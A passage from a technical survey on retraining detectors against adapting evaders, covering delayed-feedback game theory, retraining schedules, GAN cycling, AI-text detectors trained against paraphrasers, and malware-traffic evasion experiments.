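Under standard optimism, a delay of one round therefore makes the two sides' combined regret grow at least as fast as √*T*, instead of staying below a constant. The proof applies to strategies that can be any numbers, but simulations with probabilities gave the same result.

Prediction restores convergence when *n* is larger than *m*. For probabilities and *n* = *m* + 1, the paper proves that the strategies in use converge in every two-player zero-sum game, and in networks of such games, if the steps are small enough. The largest step size the proof allows shrinks with the square of *m* + 1, so it is 961 times smaller with a 30-round delay than with no delay. The bound on combined regret is 496 times as large.

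The step size matters in practice too. In simulations with η = 0.01, a delay of 30 and a weight of 35, regret still grew like √*T*, although *n* was well above *m*. The prediction assumes that the latest observed change continues for *n* rounds, but the other side's direction can change too much over 35 rounds for that assumption to hold.

### Faster convergence and varying delays

*Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) proves bounds on how quickly such play converges. The theorems cover games like *xy* in any number of dimensions, with unconstrained strategies and exactly one equilibrium. With a prediction weight of *m* + 1, the distance to equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as exp(−*ct*/*m*⁵), where *c* is a constant that depends on the game. Raising the weight to about 1.5*m* + 1 improves this bound to exp(−*ct*/(*m*² log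 *m*)), mainly because larger steps become safe.

The exponents were smaller in their simulations. Doubling a long delay made convergence take about eight times as long with the lower weight and about twice as long with the higher one. Looking further ahead than the delay seems to require can therefore save a lot of time, although the theorems don't yet account for the full gain.

Rotating copies of an algorithm also works in games. Zhuang, Tsuchiya and Ito (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Games under Delayed Feedback*, run *d* + 1 copies of an optimistic algorithm on each side. Each copy of the detector's algorithm meets only one copy of the evader's, so every pair plays its own game without delay. In two-player zero-sum games, each side's total regret is then of order *d* + 1, up to logarithmic factors, instead of order *d*². They also prove that for any learning method there is a game in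 which every player's regret is at least of order *d* + 1, so no method can do better in general. Some loss is expected because neither side receives feedback in the first *d* rounds.

For this to work, both sides must know the delay and follow the same schedule. Esposito and colleagues remove both requirements with a single algorithm that handles varying delays without knowing them in advance. An optimistic forecast based on an old result is accurate only if strategies have changed little since that result was produced. Ordinary methods penalise only the distance from the latest strategy, so the algorithm adds penalties for the distance from older strategies, including those whose results have just arrived.

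If both sides use this algorithm, each side's regret is at most of order one plus the largest number of outstanding results. Against any other opponent, regret is of order √*D*, which is the best possible rate. The theorem requires a zero-sum game with smooth payoffs that are convex for one side and concave for the other, and both players must know how steep and how curved the payoffs can be. Like Zhuang and colleagues' result, it concerns regret, so it implies that the players' average strategies approach equilibrium but not that their current strategies do.

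### When evaders learn sooner

In the convergence theorems above, both sides face the same delay. In detection, the evader often gets feedback much sooner. A spammer with a test inbox can find out within minutes whether a message got through, while the operator may wait weeks for a label.

Esposito and colleagues allow unequal delays, but their fast rate requires the players to cooperate. The players tell each other which results have arrived, and each waits to use a result until both have received theirs. Regret is then of order one plus the sum of each side's largest number of outstanding results. An evader with quick feedback has no reason to share this information or to wait. Without cooperation, the operator still has the √*D* guarantee, where *D* includes only its own delays. For a constant 30-day delay, this again means about 5.6 times the regret without delay, however quickly the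 evader learns.

That guarantee doesn't establish whether the strategies in use converge. For the *xy* game, the small-step calculation extends easily to a different delay and prediction weight on each side. The growth formula is the same, except that *m* is now the average of the two delays and *n* the average of the two weights. A detector whose labels are 14 rounds late, facing an evader with immediate feedback, therefore spirals outwards at the same rate as if both sides were 7 rounds late. If the evader takes plain gradient steps, only the detector uses prediction, and it needs a weight of at least 16 with correspondingly small steps.

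With equal delays and equal weights, the detector trails the evader by a quarter of a lap, and its gains and losses cancel out over the lap. If only the detector's labels are late and neither side extrapolates, the detector trails by more than a quarter of a lap, so it catches fewer than half of the items on average.

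## Models of how often to retrain

To respond to a new evasion, the operator has to wait for labels and the next scheduled update, then train and deploy a new detector. How much this total delay matters depends on how quickly evaders adapt.

### Speed in the two-channel game

In the four-move cycle, evasion succeeds for a share *d*/(*d* + *e*) of the time, where *d* is the number of days the detector needs to follow the evader to a new channel and *e* is the number of days the evader needs to leave a channel once the detector is watching it. With *d* = 7 and *e* = 1, this share is 87.5%. Against a detector that picks a channel at random for each item and never retrains, evasion succeeds only 50% of the time, however fast the evader is.

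This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. It assumes that items arrive at a steady rate, that the detector catches everything in the channel it watches and nothing in the other, that switching channels carries no penalty, and that each side responds only to the other's current channel. Real detectors usually recognise some older evasions, so evaders can't always reuse them as they do here.

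Responding moderately faster helps the detector little in this game. Halving *d* to 3.5 days lowers the evader's success only to 78%. The detector would have to respond as fast as the evader just to match the randomising detector, and within 2 hours and 40 minutes to catch 90% of items.

The retraining interval also affects *d* unevenly. Suppose labels arrive after 4.5 days, training takes no time, and the evader still moves one day after an update catches up with it. The first labels from the new channel then arrive 5.5 days after that update, and the detector changes channel at the next scheduled update.

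| Retraining interval | Time to follow the evader | Share of time evasion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 days | 83% |
| 3 days | 5 days | 83% |
| 5 days | 9 days | 90% |
| 7 days | 6 days | 86% |
| 14 days | 13 days | 93% |

Daily retraining is no better than retraining every three days, because the operator is waiting for labels. Retraining every five days is worse than retraining weekly, because the update on day 5 happens half a day before the labels that would have changed it arrive. Even with continuous retraining, the evader would succeed 82% of the time.

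### Who leads and who follows

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that relative speed can also determine which side is the Stackelberg leader. The faster side has time to find its best response between two moves of the slower side, so the slower side should choose each move with that response in mind, as a leader does. A detector therefore leads if it changes more slowly than the evaders and follows if it changes faster.

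Their example is a spam filter. If a filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best to write whatever gets past it. If the operator retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the clicks they get depend on the filters the operator trains in response, and hardly at all on the current one. They then do best to send messages that lead the operator to train a filter favourable to them.

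Zrnic and colleagues prove that play approaches a different equilibrium depending on which side moves faster. In each epoch of their model, the slower side moves once and then the faster side moves many times. Neither side needs to know the other's payoffs, but each equilibrium and each best response must be unique. Evaders must also have low regret. Against a slow detector, regret compares their messages with others they could have sent to the same filter. Against a fast detector, it also accounts for how the filter would have reacted to those other messages, much as policy regret does for an operator. Spammers who only respond to the filter they see may not have low regret in this second sense.

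A slow detector can reach its equilibrium by trial and error. In each epoch, the operator deploys a slightly altered detector, measures its loss once evaders have responded, and adjusts. If that loss is a convex function of the detector's parameters, the total excess loss over *T* epochs is of order *T*^(3/4). Cutting the average excess tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many epochs, which is impractical if an epoch lasts a month.

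A fast detector can use any training method that converges between the evaders' moves. The theorem for this case gives no rate of convergence, and it requires evaders' choices to vary continuously with what they have seen, which excludes evaders that jump from one channel to another. Both theorems apply only when one side adapts much faster than the other, so they don't cover sides that adapt at about the same speed.

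### When both sides prefer the evaders to lead

Following can be better for the operator than leading, and sometimes this is better for the evaders too. Zrnic and colleagues prove this first for linear regression, where the amounts are easy to calculate. Everyone can shift their features by up to a distance *B* to raise their predicted score. With *B* = 2 and true weights of length 1, the operator's avoidable loss is 0.4 if it leads and 0.25 if it follows. Their gain rises from 0.4 when the operator leads to 0.5 when they lead. They then shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the operator rely less on the features.

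The model in this example has no constant term. If it had one, the operator could subtract the uniform shift and would do equally well in either order.

The result for logistic regression, that neither side does worse when the evaders lead, holds for any data and is closer to detection because only malicious items move. In simulations with *B* = 2, both sides did clearly better with the evaders leading when 10% or 50% of items were benign. The two equilibria coincided when 90% were benign, and at every tested mix when *B* was 1. Fraud usually makes up less than 10% of items, so the order of play may make little difference there. The simulations also ran for 50,000 epochs with 200 updates by the faster side in each, far more than any real operator and evader would make.

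If the evaders' gain is exactly the detector's loss, the operator still prefers to follow, but the evaders no longer prefer to lead. In the logistic model, once the detector is fixed, the shift that most raises the scores of malicious items is also the one that most raises the operator's loss. Zrnic and colleagues point out that moving second in a zero-sum game is never worse for either player, which explains why the operator prefers to follow. The evaders gain by leading in the logistic model because they care only about their own scores, while the operator's loss also includes errors on benign items. If the payoffs are exactly opposed, the evaders lose whatever the operator gains by following, so neither side wants to lead.

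The two-channel game is an extreme case, because a side that moves first with a fixed channel loses every item. Between the two orders of play, the share *d*/(*d* + *e*) ranges from near 0 when the detector is much faster to near 1 when the evader is much faster. Speed matters unless the detector randomises for each item.

Zrnic and colleagues assume that evaders keep to a fixed pace. They note that if both sides could choose their pace and both preferred to lead, each might slow down until the two sides stopped interacting. When their payoffs are opposed, each side instead tries to be faster than the other.

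### Deploying every update or saving them up

An operator who adjusts the detector slightly after each labelled item can deploy every adjustment or wait until there are several. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues call these greedy and lazy deployment in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020). In their model, evaders react to each deployed detector immediately and in a fixed way. With greedy deployment, each new item is a reaction to the latest adjustment. With lazy deployment, the operator makes many adjustments using items that react to the same detector, so each deployment is close to a full retraining. Both methods converge to the stable detector if ρ, the ratio measuring the strength of the reaction, is below 1.

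A strong reaction slows greedy deployment more. For large *k*, the bound on the deployed detector's squared distance from the stable detector after *k* deployments is proportional to 1/((1 − ρ)²*k*). The bound is 4 times as large at ρ = 0.5 as it is with no reaction, and 100 times as large at ρ = 0.9.

Lazy deployment needs more items but far fewer deployments if the operator waits longer each time. The table shows how many of each are enough to come within 0.01 of the stable detector, ignoring constants and a small correction to the exponents.

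| Items collected before deployment *k* | Deployments | Total items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| *k*² | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| *k*⁴ | 10 | 100,000 |

Simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues are consistent with this. When they estimated an average that shifted in response to the estimate, greedy deployment did better with a weak reaction and lazy deployment with a strong one. In a simulated credit-scoring task, greedy deployment did better when applicants could barely adjust their features. Lazy deployment did much better when the reaction was far too strong for either method's guarantee to apply, and it improved further with longer waits between deployments.

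In this model evaders react fully and immediately, so waiting longer gives the operator cleaner data about the reaction. In the two-channel game, the same wait gives the evader more days in which every item gets through. Lazy deployment therefore suits a loop that approaches a stable point but can be very harmful in one that cycles.

Changes unrelated to the detector complicate the comparison. Lee and Zrnic prove low regret for greedy deployment only if the movement of the stable detector shrinks faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds so far. For lazy deployment with growing batches, they need only the average movement per round to go to zero. They don't know whether greedy deployment is really worse in this respect or whether a better proof would remove the difference.

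### A cost for every change of detector

Updates also cost money, since each new detector has to be tested and deployed. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) adds a fixed charge to the operator's loss each time the operator changes detectors. The evader is oblivious, meaning that it sets the losses of all *N* candidate detectors for every round in advance.

The effect of the charge for changing detectors depends on what the operator can observe. If it learns the loss of every candidate, it can keep regret, including the charges, to order √(*T* ln *N*), the same rate as without charges. If it learns only the loss of the detector it deployed, regret must grow like *T*^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In this second case, multiplying the charge by eight doubles the regret. Over 3,650 rounds, √*T* is about 60 and *T*^(2/3) is about 237.

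To prove the lower bound, Dekel and colleagues let the losses of all candidates wander up and down together, with one candidate's loss lower than the rest by about *T*^(−1/3). An operator that keeps the same detector sees only the common movement, so it has to switch to learn which candidate is better. They design the movement so that each switch reveals very little, and the operator needs about *T*^(2/3) switches to find the best candidate. If it switches less, it incurs this extra loss in most of the *T* rounds, which also adds up to about *T*^(2/3).

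This also limits how rarely an operator can update. Any method that uses only the deployed detector's losses and guarantees regret of order √*T*, before charges for switching are added, can be forced to switch detectors in a constant fraction of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. A method that guarantees only regret of order *T*^(2/3) can still be forced to make about *T*^(2/3) switches.

An operator who keeps its labelled items can avoid most of this, because it can score every candidate on them without deploying it. It can then achieve the √*T* rate with, for example, the shrinking dartboard method of Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler. After each round, the operator keeps its detector with probability β^loss and otherwise draws a replacement according to the current multiplicative weights. Each detector is in use with the same probability as under standard multiplicative weights, but changes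 are rare. With the usual β for 365 rounds, the operator always keeps a detector that was right and has a 94% chance of keeping one that was wrong.

That reluctance to change is dangerous if evaders can find out which detector is in use. In the two-channel game, the detector would typically miss dozens of items before changing channel, then might catch one before the evader changed too, so nearly everything would get through. The √*T* guarantee still holds, but it doesn't cover evaders who probe the detector.

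*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settles the remaining logarithmic factor for operators who see only the deployed detector's loss. The best possible total of regret and charges is of order *N*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3)/log^(2/3)(2 + *T*/*N*), or *T* if that is smaller. The standard approach of keeping one detector throughout each block is therefore slightly suboptimal. Gan's method makes up to four changes at random times within a block and gives more weight to losses observed close to a change. The common movement has had little time to alter those losses, so they give a cleaner comparison of the detectors used before and after the change.

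This is the opposite of the advice for the block method against evaders with memory, which was to ignore the first rounds after a change. Those rounds are the most misleading if the evaders react and the most informative if they don't.

### Schedules that weigh the cost of retraining

Recent work on when to retrain mostly treats the data as drifting on their own. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, minimise the total cost of errors and retraining over *T* periods. Let *c* be the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every item in a period wrong. Let *L* be the most that the error rates of two successive models can differ on the same data. The best schedule then has at most

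*T* − √(*c*/*L*)

retrainings. For example, suppose that each month's model is at most one percentage point better than the last, and that retraining costs as much as half a month of nothing but errors. The operator should then retrain at most four times a year. If retraining costs three times as much, it shouldn't retrain at all.

The bound is much less useful when an evader responds to each detector. In the two-channel game, one detector can catch everything while the next catches nothing, so *L* is 1. With the same cost of half a month, the bound allows 11 retrainings a year.

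Regol and colleagues also propose a method that forecasts the accuracy of current and future models from a short record of past ones. It retrains when doing so lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost. Across a range of retraining costs, it had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity prices with a low retraining cost, it retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. On the dataset closest to detection, which consists of genuine and fake reviews, its total cost was 0.1293, against 0.1294 for the next best method.

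The forecasts assume that a model's accuracy in a given month doesn't depend on which models the operator deployed before. This is reasonable for electricity prices, but fake reviewers may well react to the detector, and replaying old reviews can't show how they would have reacted to a different retraining schedule.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) also assumes passive drift. It reports 3,933 simulated runs of a linear classifier on artificial data, network-intrusion records and loan records, with abrupt, gradual or recurring changes. Labels arrived immediately, and each run allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. When the classifier also learned from every item between retrainings, the schedule made no practical difference, and never retraining did just as well. This fits the earlier finding that greedy deployment works best when the data react weakly to the classifier, since here they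 don't react at all.

Without those small updates, the schedule mattered a great deal. The table gives accuracy on the artificial data after the change began.

| Rule for retraining | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test finds drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
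| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The threshold rule often used up its retrainings on random noise before the real change came, while the statistical test missed most gradual changes. The rules that react to errors performed better on recurring change, the case that most resembles cycling evaders, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. An opponent could also exploit such rules, for instance by causing brief bursts of errors until the retraining budget ran out, though Dasari didn't test this.

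Slow deployment affected fixed schedules much as label delay does in the two-channel game. When updates were due every 500 steps but each took 520 to train and deploy, the simulator skipped every other update.

The best interval under passive drift can be very different from the best interval against an opponent. Suppose an update costs as much as 50 missed items, and passive drift makes the detector miss one more item per day for each day since its last update. Updating every *r* days then costs as much as 50/*r* + *r*/2 missed items per day, which is lowest at *r* = 10. If updates were four times as expensive, the best interval would be 20 days.

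In the two-channel game, an update that catches up with the evader catches items for the *e* days the evader takes to move, then nothing, whatever the interval between updates. If the evader sends 40 items a day and moves after one day, each update catches 40 items and is never worth its cost of 50. If the evader takes two days, each update catches 80, and the operator should retrain as soon as new labels can change the detector. With labels four and a half days late, retraining on that schedule still gains fewer than five items a day after costs. Randomising for each item would catch 20 a day without any updates.

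## Experiments that train detectors against generators

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the most studied case of a detector (the discriminator) and an evader (the generator) learning together. Researchers can inspect both networks at every step, so they can check directly whether the networks' strategies cycle. But in most experiments, they report only how good the generated items are.

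### Generators that circle the data

In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues trained a generator and a discriminator on points in eight tight clusters, evenly spaced around a circle. The generator had two hidden layers of 128 units, the discriminator had one hidden layer, and the two took turns updating. The generator put almost all its points on one cluster at a time and kept moving from cluster to cluster. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator learning to reject the current cluster, which the generator then leaves, much as in the four-move cycle but with eight channels. A second generator, which drew handwritten digits column by column, also rotated through digit-like blobs.

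Metz and colleagues stopped the rotation by accounting for the discriminator's later updates when they trained the generator. Before each generator update, they simulated several discriminator updates and calculated how the generator's loss would change as a result. With 10 simulated updates, the generator spread its points over all eight clusters and settled.

The discriminator's capacity also affected how varied the generator's output was. On images that combined three digits, with 1,000 possible combinations, the generator produced about 31 combinations against a small discriminator and 628 against one twice as wide. Simulating 10 updates raised these numbers to 327 and 817.

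Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, observed a cycle in an even simpler task. The real data were a cloud of points centred on (3, 4). The generator had to learn the centre, the discriminator was linear, and both updated at the same time. With ordinary gradient steps, the generator's estimate circled the correct centre indefinitely, although the average of its estimates was correct. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra discriminator updates made the circle smaller but didn't remove it. The extra updates helped most. With optimistic steps, which extrapolate from the last two rounds, the estimate converged.

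They then trained convolutional networks on 40,000 short DNA sequences drawn from a known distribution, with 50 runs per setting. Optimistic training brought the generated distribution closer to the true one than ordinary methods did. It worked better with one discriminator update per generator update than with five, perhaps because an opponent that updates five times is harder to predict. An optimistic version of Adam, a standard training algorithm, also generated better small photographs than ordinary Adam. Neither test tracked the networks' strategies over time, so the gains could come from faster learning as well as less cycling.

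### Two learning rates and gradient penalties

If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can stay close to its best response. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) uses this to prove that training with separate learning rates converges to a local equilibrium, where neither side gains from a small change. The proof assumes smooth networks, shrinking step sizes and stable best responses.

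The experiments compared one learning rate shared by the generator and discriminator with a separate rate for each, running each setting eight times on images. They measured results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID is better. DCGAN and WGAN-GP were standard GAN designs at the time.

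| Design and images | Best FID, one rate | Best FID, two rates |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 21.4 | 12.5 |
| DCGAN, small photographs | 37.7 | 36.9 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 70.4 | 57.5 |
| WGAN-GP, small photographs | 29.3 | 24.8 |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 20.5 | 9.5 |

When both networks shared one learning rate, every DCGAN run on faces and bedrooms eventually diverged. But the results don't establish that a faster detector stabilizes training, because the generator had the higher rate in the DCGAN tests with separate rates, 50 times higher for faces. Heusel and colleagues note that a learning rate doesn't translate directly into how much one network disturbs the other. That is reasonable, but it leaves unclear which network was effectively faster. Tuning two rates also gives more freedom than tuning one, and Mescheder and colleagues found that separate rates didn't help in the Dirac-GAN.

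Mescheder and colleagues tested their own remedy, the penalty on the discriminator's slope, on four two-dimensional datasets with six network designs. They trained for 50,000 steps, measured the earth mover's distance to the real data, and reported results from each method's best settings. Training with the penalty did slightly better than training without it. Unpenalised training also converged in these tests, though to a different kind of equilibrium, so it does not always rotate.

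The difference was larger on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and on high-resolution faces. A penalty at the real images kept training stable, whereas without it the generator soon produced only a few kinds of image. Mescheder and colleagues caution that no available measure reliably detects a failure to converge on data this complex.

### Old fakes and old detectors

In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained the discriminator on the generator's earlier images as well as its current ones. The generator, called a refiner, altered computer-drawn pictures of eyes to look like photographs, with a penalty on large changes to preserve the direction of gaze. They used 1.2 million drawn images and 214,000 real ones. The refiner was a residual network and the discriminator a small convolutional network,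 and they updated the refiner several times for each discriminator update.

Half of the fakes in each discriminator update came from the current refiner and half from a buffer of earlier fakes. To measure the buffer's effect, Shrivastava and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate gaze from the refined images and tested it on real photographs. Its average error was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 without. A network trained on the unrefined drawings had an error of 11.2 degrees, so refining without the buffer increased the error.

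Shrivastava and colleagues argue that a discriminator trained only on the latest fakes forgets older ones, which lets the refiner bring back old flaws. That would be cycling, but they compared final results and didn't track whether particular flaws returned.

Metz and colleagues tried keeping old discriminators instead of old fakes. Training the generator against a group of recent discriminators brought no visible improvement on the eight clusters. When they used five discriminators saved at wider intervals, training became less stable as the intervals grew. They suggest that each discriminator is accurate only in regions where it had training data, so the generator learns to produce fakes where the frozen discriminators are inaccurate, and the newer ones overcorrect.

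The two results are compatible because retraining on a buffer of old fakes corrects blind spots the current detector might otherwise develop, while a frozen detector keeps the ones it has. This favours storing old evasions over relying on old detectors, at least if evaders can probe all the saved detectors. It also agrees with Li, Vorobeychik and Chen's analysis of retraining on accumulated evasions, although no GAN experiment here tests their guarantee.

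### R3GAN and local convergence

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced R3GAN, which combines slope penalties with a relativistic loss that scores each fake relative to a real item. Under the ordinary loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its fakes just past one boundary, which encourages it to produce only a few kinds of item. The relativistic loss keeps a boundary near each real item.

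Their convergence argument concerns small displacements from equilibrium. Close to that point, training acts on a displacement almost like a fixed matrix, whose eigenvalues determine whether the displacement grows, shrinks or rotates. The Dirac-GAN shows how this works. All its real items score zero, so the relativistic loss gives the same equations as the ordinary one. With a slope penalty of weight γ, Mescheder and colleagues' formula for the eigenvalues becomes

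−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4).

Without a penalty, the eigenvalues are ±*i*/2, so the motion is pure rotation. With a penalty of γ = 0.2 and very small steps, each lap ends at about 28% of its starting distance from equilibrium. Once γ reaches 1, the rotation disappears.

Huang and colleagues use the same eigenvalue test to extend Mescheder and colleagues' local convergence theorem for general networks so that it covers the relativistic loss. They also prove that training with this loss can fail to converge without a penalty.

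They then trained small residual networks on the images of three digits and counted how many of the 1,000 combinations the generator produced.

| Loss | Penalty at real items only | Penalty at real and generated items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | diverged | 693 |
| Relativistic | diverged | 1,000 |

Penalizing the discriminator's slope only at real items is enough to prove local convergence, but training with that penalty alone diverged. The relativistic version still diverged at penalty weights from 0.1 to 100. Early in training the fakes are far from the real items, so the penalty barely restrains the discriminator's slope at the fakes, and that slope exploded. A proof of local convergence therefore gives an operator little assurance about a loop that starts far from equilibrium.

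R3GAN, which doesn't use the training tricks of the established StyleGAN2, reached an FID of 2.75 on face photographs, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. These scores don't measure convergence. In shorter runs, changing the loss lowered the FID of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 only from 12.46 to 11.65, while newer network designs lowered it to about 7.05.

Researchers are still looking for other remedies. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) derives conditions under which anchoring the generator to an average of its past parameters makes the Dirac-GAN converge locally. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists cycling as a limitation of GAN training.

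### Oscillating curves

The eight clusters and the cloud of points give direct evidence of cycling because the generator's whole output can be plotted. Loss and quality curves are much weaker evidence because they can oscillate for other reasons, and they might stay nearly flat while a generator moves among clusters that are equally easy to imitate.

Such curves are ambiguous. *Sign Language Video Synthesis via Loss-Guided Multi-Expert GANs* (2026) reports cutting one run at 6.78 million steps because later versions oscillated more. Its curves track image quality, which can rise and fall without the same errors coming back.

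*Learning Kinetic Monte Carlo stochastic dynamics with Deep Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) reports a different kind of instability, in which the losses drift in one direction instead of cycling. The ideal loss in that study is log 2, which corresponds to a discriminator that can only guess. When the researchers removed either the added noise or the convolutional layers, the losses approached log 2 and then drifted away.

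A smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee a better generator either. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical GANs for the Generation of Adversarial Network Flows* (2026) compares generators of artificial network traffic, a task closer to security. The classical GAN's discriminator loss oscillated, which the paper attributes to the generator switching between modes. The hybrid quantum version's loss stabilised within a few epochs, but the classical generator matched real traffic more closely, with a best discrepancy of 0.026 against the hybrid's 0.046.

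### Text detectors trained against paraphrasers

In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) jointly trained a paraphraser and a detector meant for practical use. They took 160,000 web documents written by people and had a language model continue the opening of each. The paraphraser, built on T5-large, rewrote these continuations, and the detector, built on RoBERTa-large, learned to tell human text from AI text.

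Hu and colleagues trained the paraphraser and the detector alternately, on up to 256 stored pairs of texts at a time. They first updated the paraphraser by reinforcement learning, using the detector's "human" score as the reward. They then trained the detector on the human texts, the original AI texts and the new paraphrases. They continued until the validation loss settled, and repeated the experiment for eight language models.

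The metric is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random AI-written text as more suspicious than a random human-written one. Guessing scores 0.5. The table shows averages over the eight models and four datasets.

| AI text to detect | RADAR | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.856 | 0.904 |
| Rewritten by RADAR's own paraphraser | 0.922 | 0.820 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.857 | 0.651 |

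Hu and colleagues plot the training curves for one of the eight models. Both losses and the detector's validation score flatten. This is weak evidence of an equilibrium, because the learning rates fell steadily during training, which flattens curves anyway. Hu and colleagues also selected the detector with the best validation score, which was not necessarily the last one trained.

RADAR's score of 0.922 against its own paraphraser means that training ended with the detector well ahead, perhaps because the paraphraser was too weak or stopped learning too early. The test with GPT-3.5-Turbo used a new paraphraser that never received the detector's scores, so it doesn't show how RADAR would perform against an evader that kept adapting.

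*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) tests eight detectors, including RADAR, against a paraphraser guided by a trained detector, and attributes the attack's strength to that guidance. A robustness test with an unguided paraphraser can therefore be too easy.

Some newer detectors still train against a fixed opponent. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) adds rewrites by DIPPER, an existing paraphraser, to the training data. DIPPER doesn't learn from the detector, so this simulates only one round of retraining and can't show whether repeated rounds would converge.

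Fixed paraphrasers also vary greatly in strength. Paraphrasing severely weakened most of the detectors that Hu and colleagues compared with RADAR. But in a sample from *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), the detector Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.96 on paraphrased machine text and 0.95 on the originals. The paper also tested paraphrasing every document before scoring it, so that the evader wouldn't control the final wording. This lowered the two scores to 0.77 and 0.81, because the paraphraser overwrote the traces that the detector relies on.

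### What carries over to security

GANs are trained to produce a good generator. At the ideal equilibrium the discriminator can only guess, so a detector that reached this point would be useless to its operator. Real evaders can't imitate benign items completely. A scammer, for example, still has to ask for money. Shrivastava and colleagues' penalty on large changes is closer to that constraint than letting the generator produce anything.

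The GAN experiments also score the generator. Operators need to know the detector's catch rate on fakes from other sources, and a remedy that improves generated images might not raise it. RADAR's test with an unfamiliar paraphraser comes closer to measuring that rate.

The feedback also differs. A GAN's discriminator gives the generator gradients, which show how to change each fake. RADAR's paraphraser gets only a score, like an evader who can query a detector, and many real evaders get even less. Simulating the discriminator's next updates, as some generators do, requires access that these evaders don't have. A buffer of old fakes is easier to transfer to real detectors, since the operator controls its own training data.

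GAN labels are immediate and always correct because the researcher knows which items the generator made, so these experiments can't measure the effect of label delay. Both networks can update thousands of times an hour on one machine, and some experiments vary the discriminator's speed. When Metz and colleagues let the generator take five steps for each discriminator step, the generator had to simulate five discriminator updates, rather than three, to settle on the eight clusters.

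## Experiments that repeat attack and retraining

Researchers have run the retraining loop with detectors for malware, network intrusions and online influence campaigns. Evaders in these experiments must disguise an item while keeping it working, a constraint that most GAN generators don't face. In several of the experiments, very few evasions succeed by the end, and some researchers call that an equilibrium. However, the evader may have failed because it searched too little or was allowed too few changes, so the claim depends on how thorough the search was.

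### A single retraining

Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, studied a classifier that flags the traffic of botnets, which are networks of infected computers under remote control. Their data came from Locked Shields, a large annual cyberdefence exercise. The evader learned by trial and error to disguise traffic in up to five small steps. After one retraining on these evasions, the classifier stopped most later attacks of the same kind, so the loop had reached a fixed point.

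Schroeder de Witt and colleagues doubt that this fixed point would hold in practice. Limiting the evader to small changes makes sense only if it loses more by making larger ones, and they argue that real attackers can change their traffic statistics drastically and lose almost nothing. An evader whose small changes fail would then make bigger ones. In the two-channel game, too, play settles only if using channel B brings a large enough loss.

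They also tested another attack on a classifier they had not retrained. The attack succeeded 15% of the time when its changes were limited to a hundredth of a feature's standard deviation, and 97% of the time when the limit was ten times higher. But they didn't repeat the retraining experiment with larger changes, so the argument that the fixed point is unstable has not been confirmed by experiment.

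They also trained an attacker and a detector together in a simulation. The attacker soon fooled the detector reliably, then suddenly stopped fooling it at all. The detector recovered briefly before its score fell to about 0.4 and stayed there, for reasons they could not explain. A reversal in these scores, like one in a GAN's training curves, isn't enough to establish cycling.

### Every detector against every attack

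Cycling is easier to recognise in a table with one row per detector version and one column per attack version. If the detector cycles, an attack that stopped working against one version works again against a later one.

Novo and Morla (2020), in *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, produced tables of this kind for a neural network that detects malware communicating with its controllers. They used 7,672 malicious connections and as many normal ones, each described by 86 features. Attack 1 targeted the original detector, and detector 1 was the result of retraining on attack 1. Attack 2 targeted detector 1, and so on for five rounds. They ran the loop under three rules for the malicious half of the training data:

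- only the newest evasions
- the original malware and the newest evasions
- the original malware and all evasions so far

The next table gives the percentage of malicious connections that each detector missed under the second rule.

| Detector | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0 | 92.1 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 32.5 |
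| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 59.7 | 0.1 | 78.6 |
| 3 | 85.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 32.1 |
| 4 | 25.4 | 59.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 55.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

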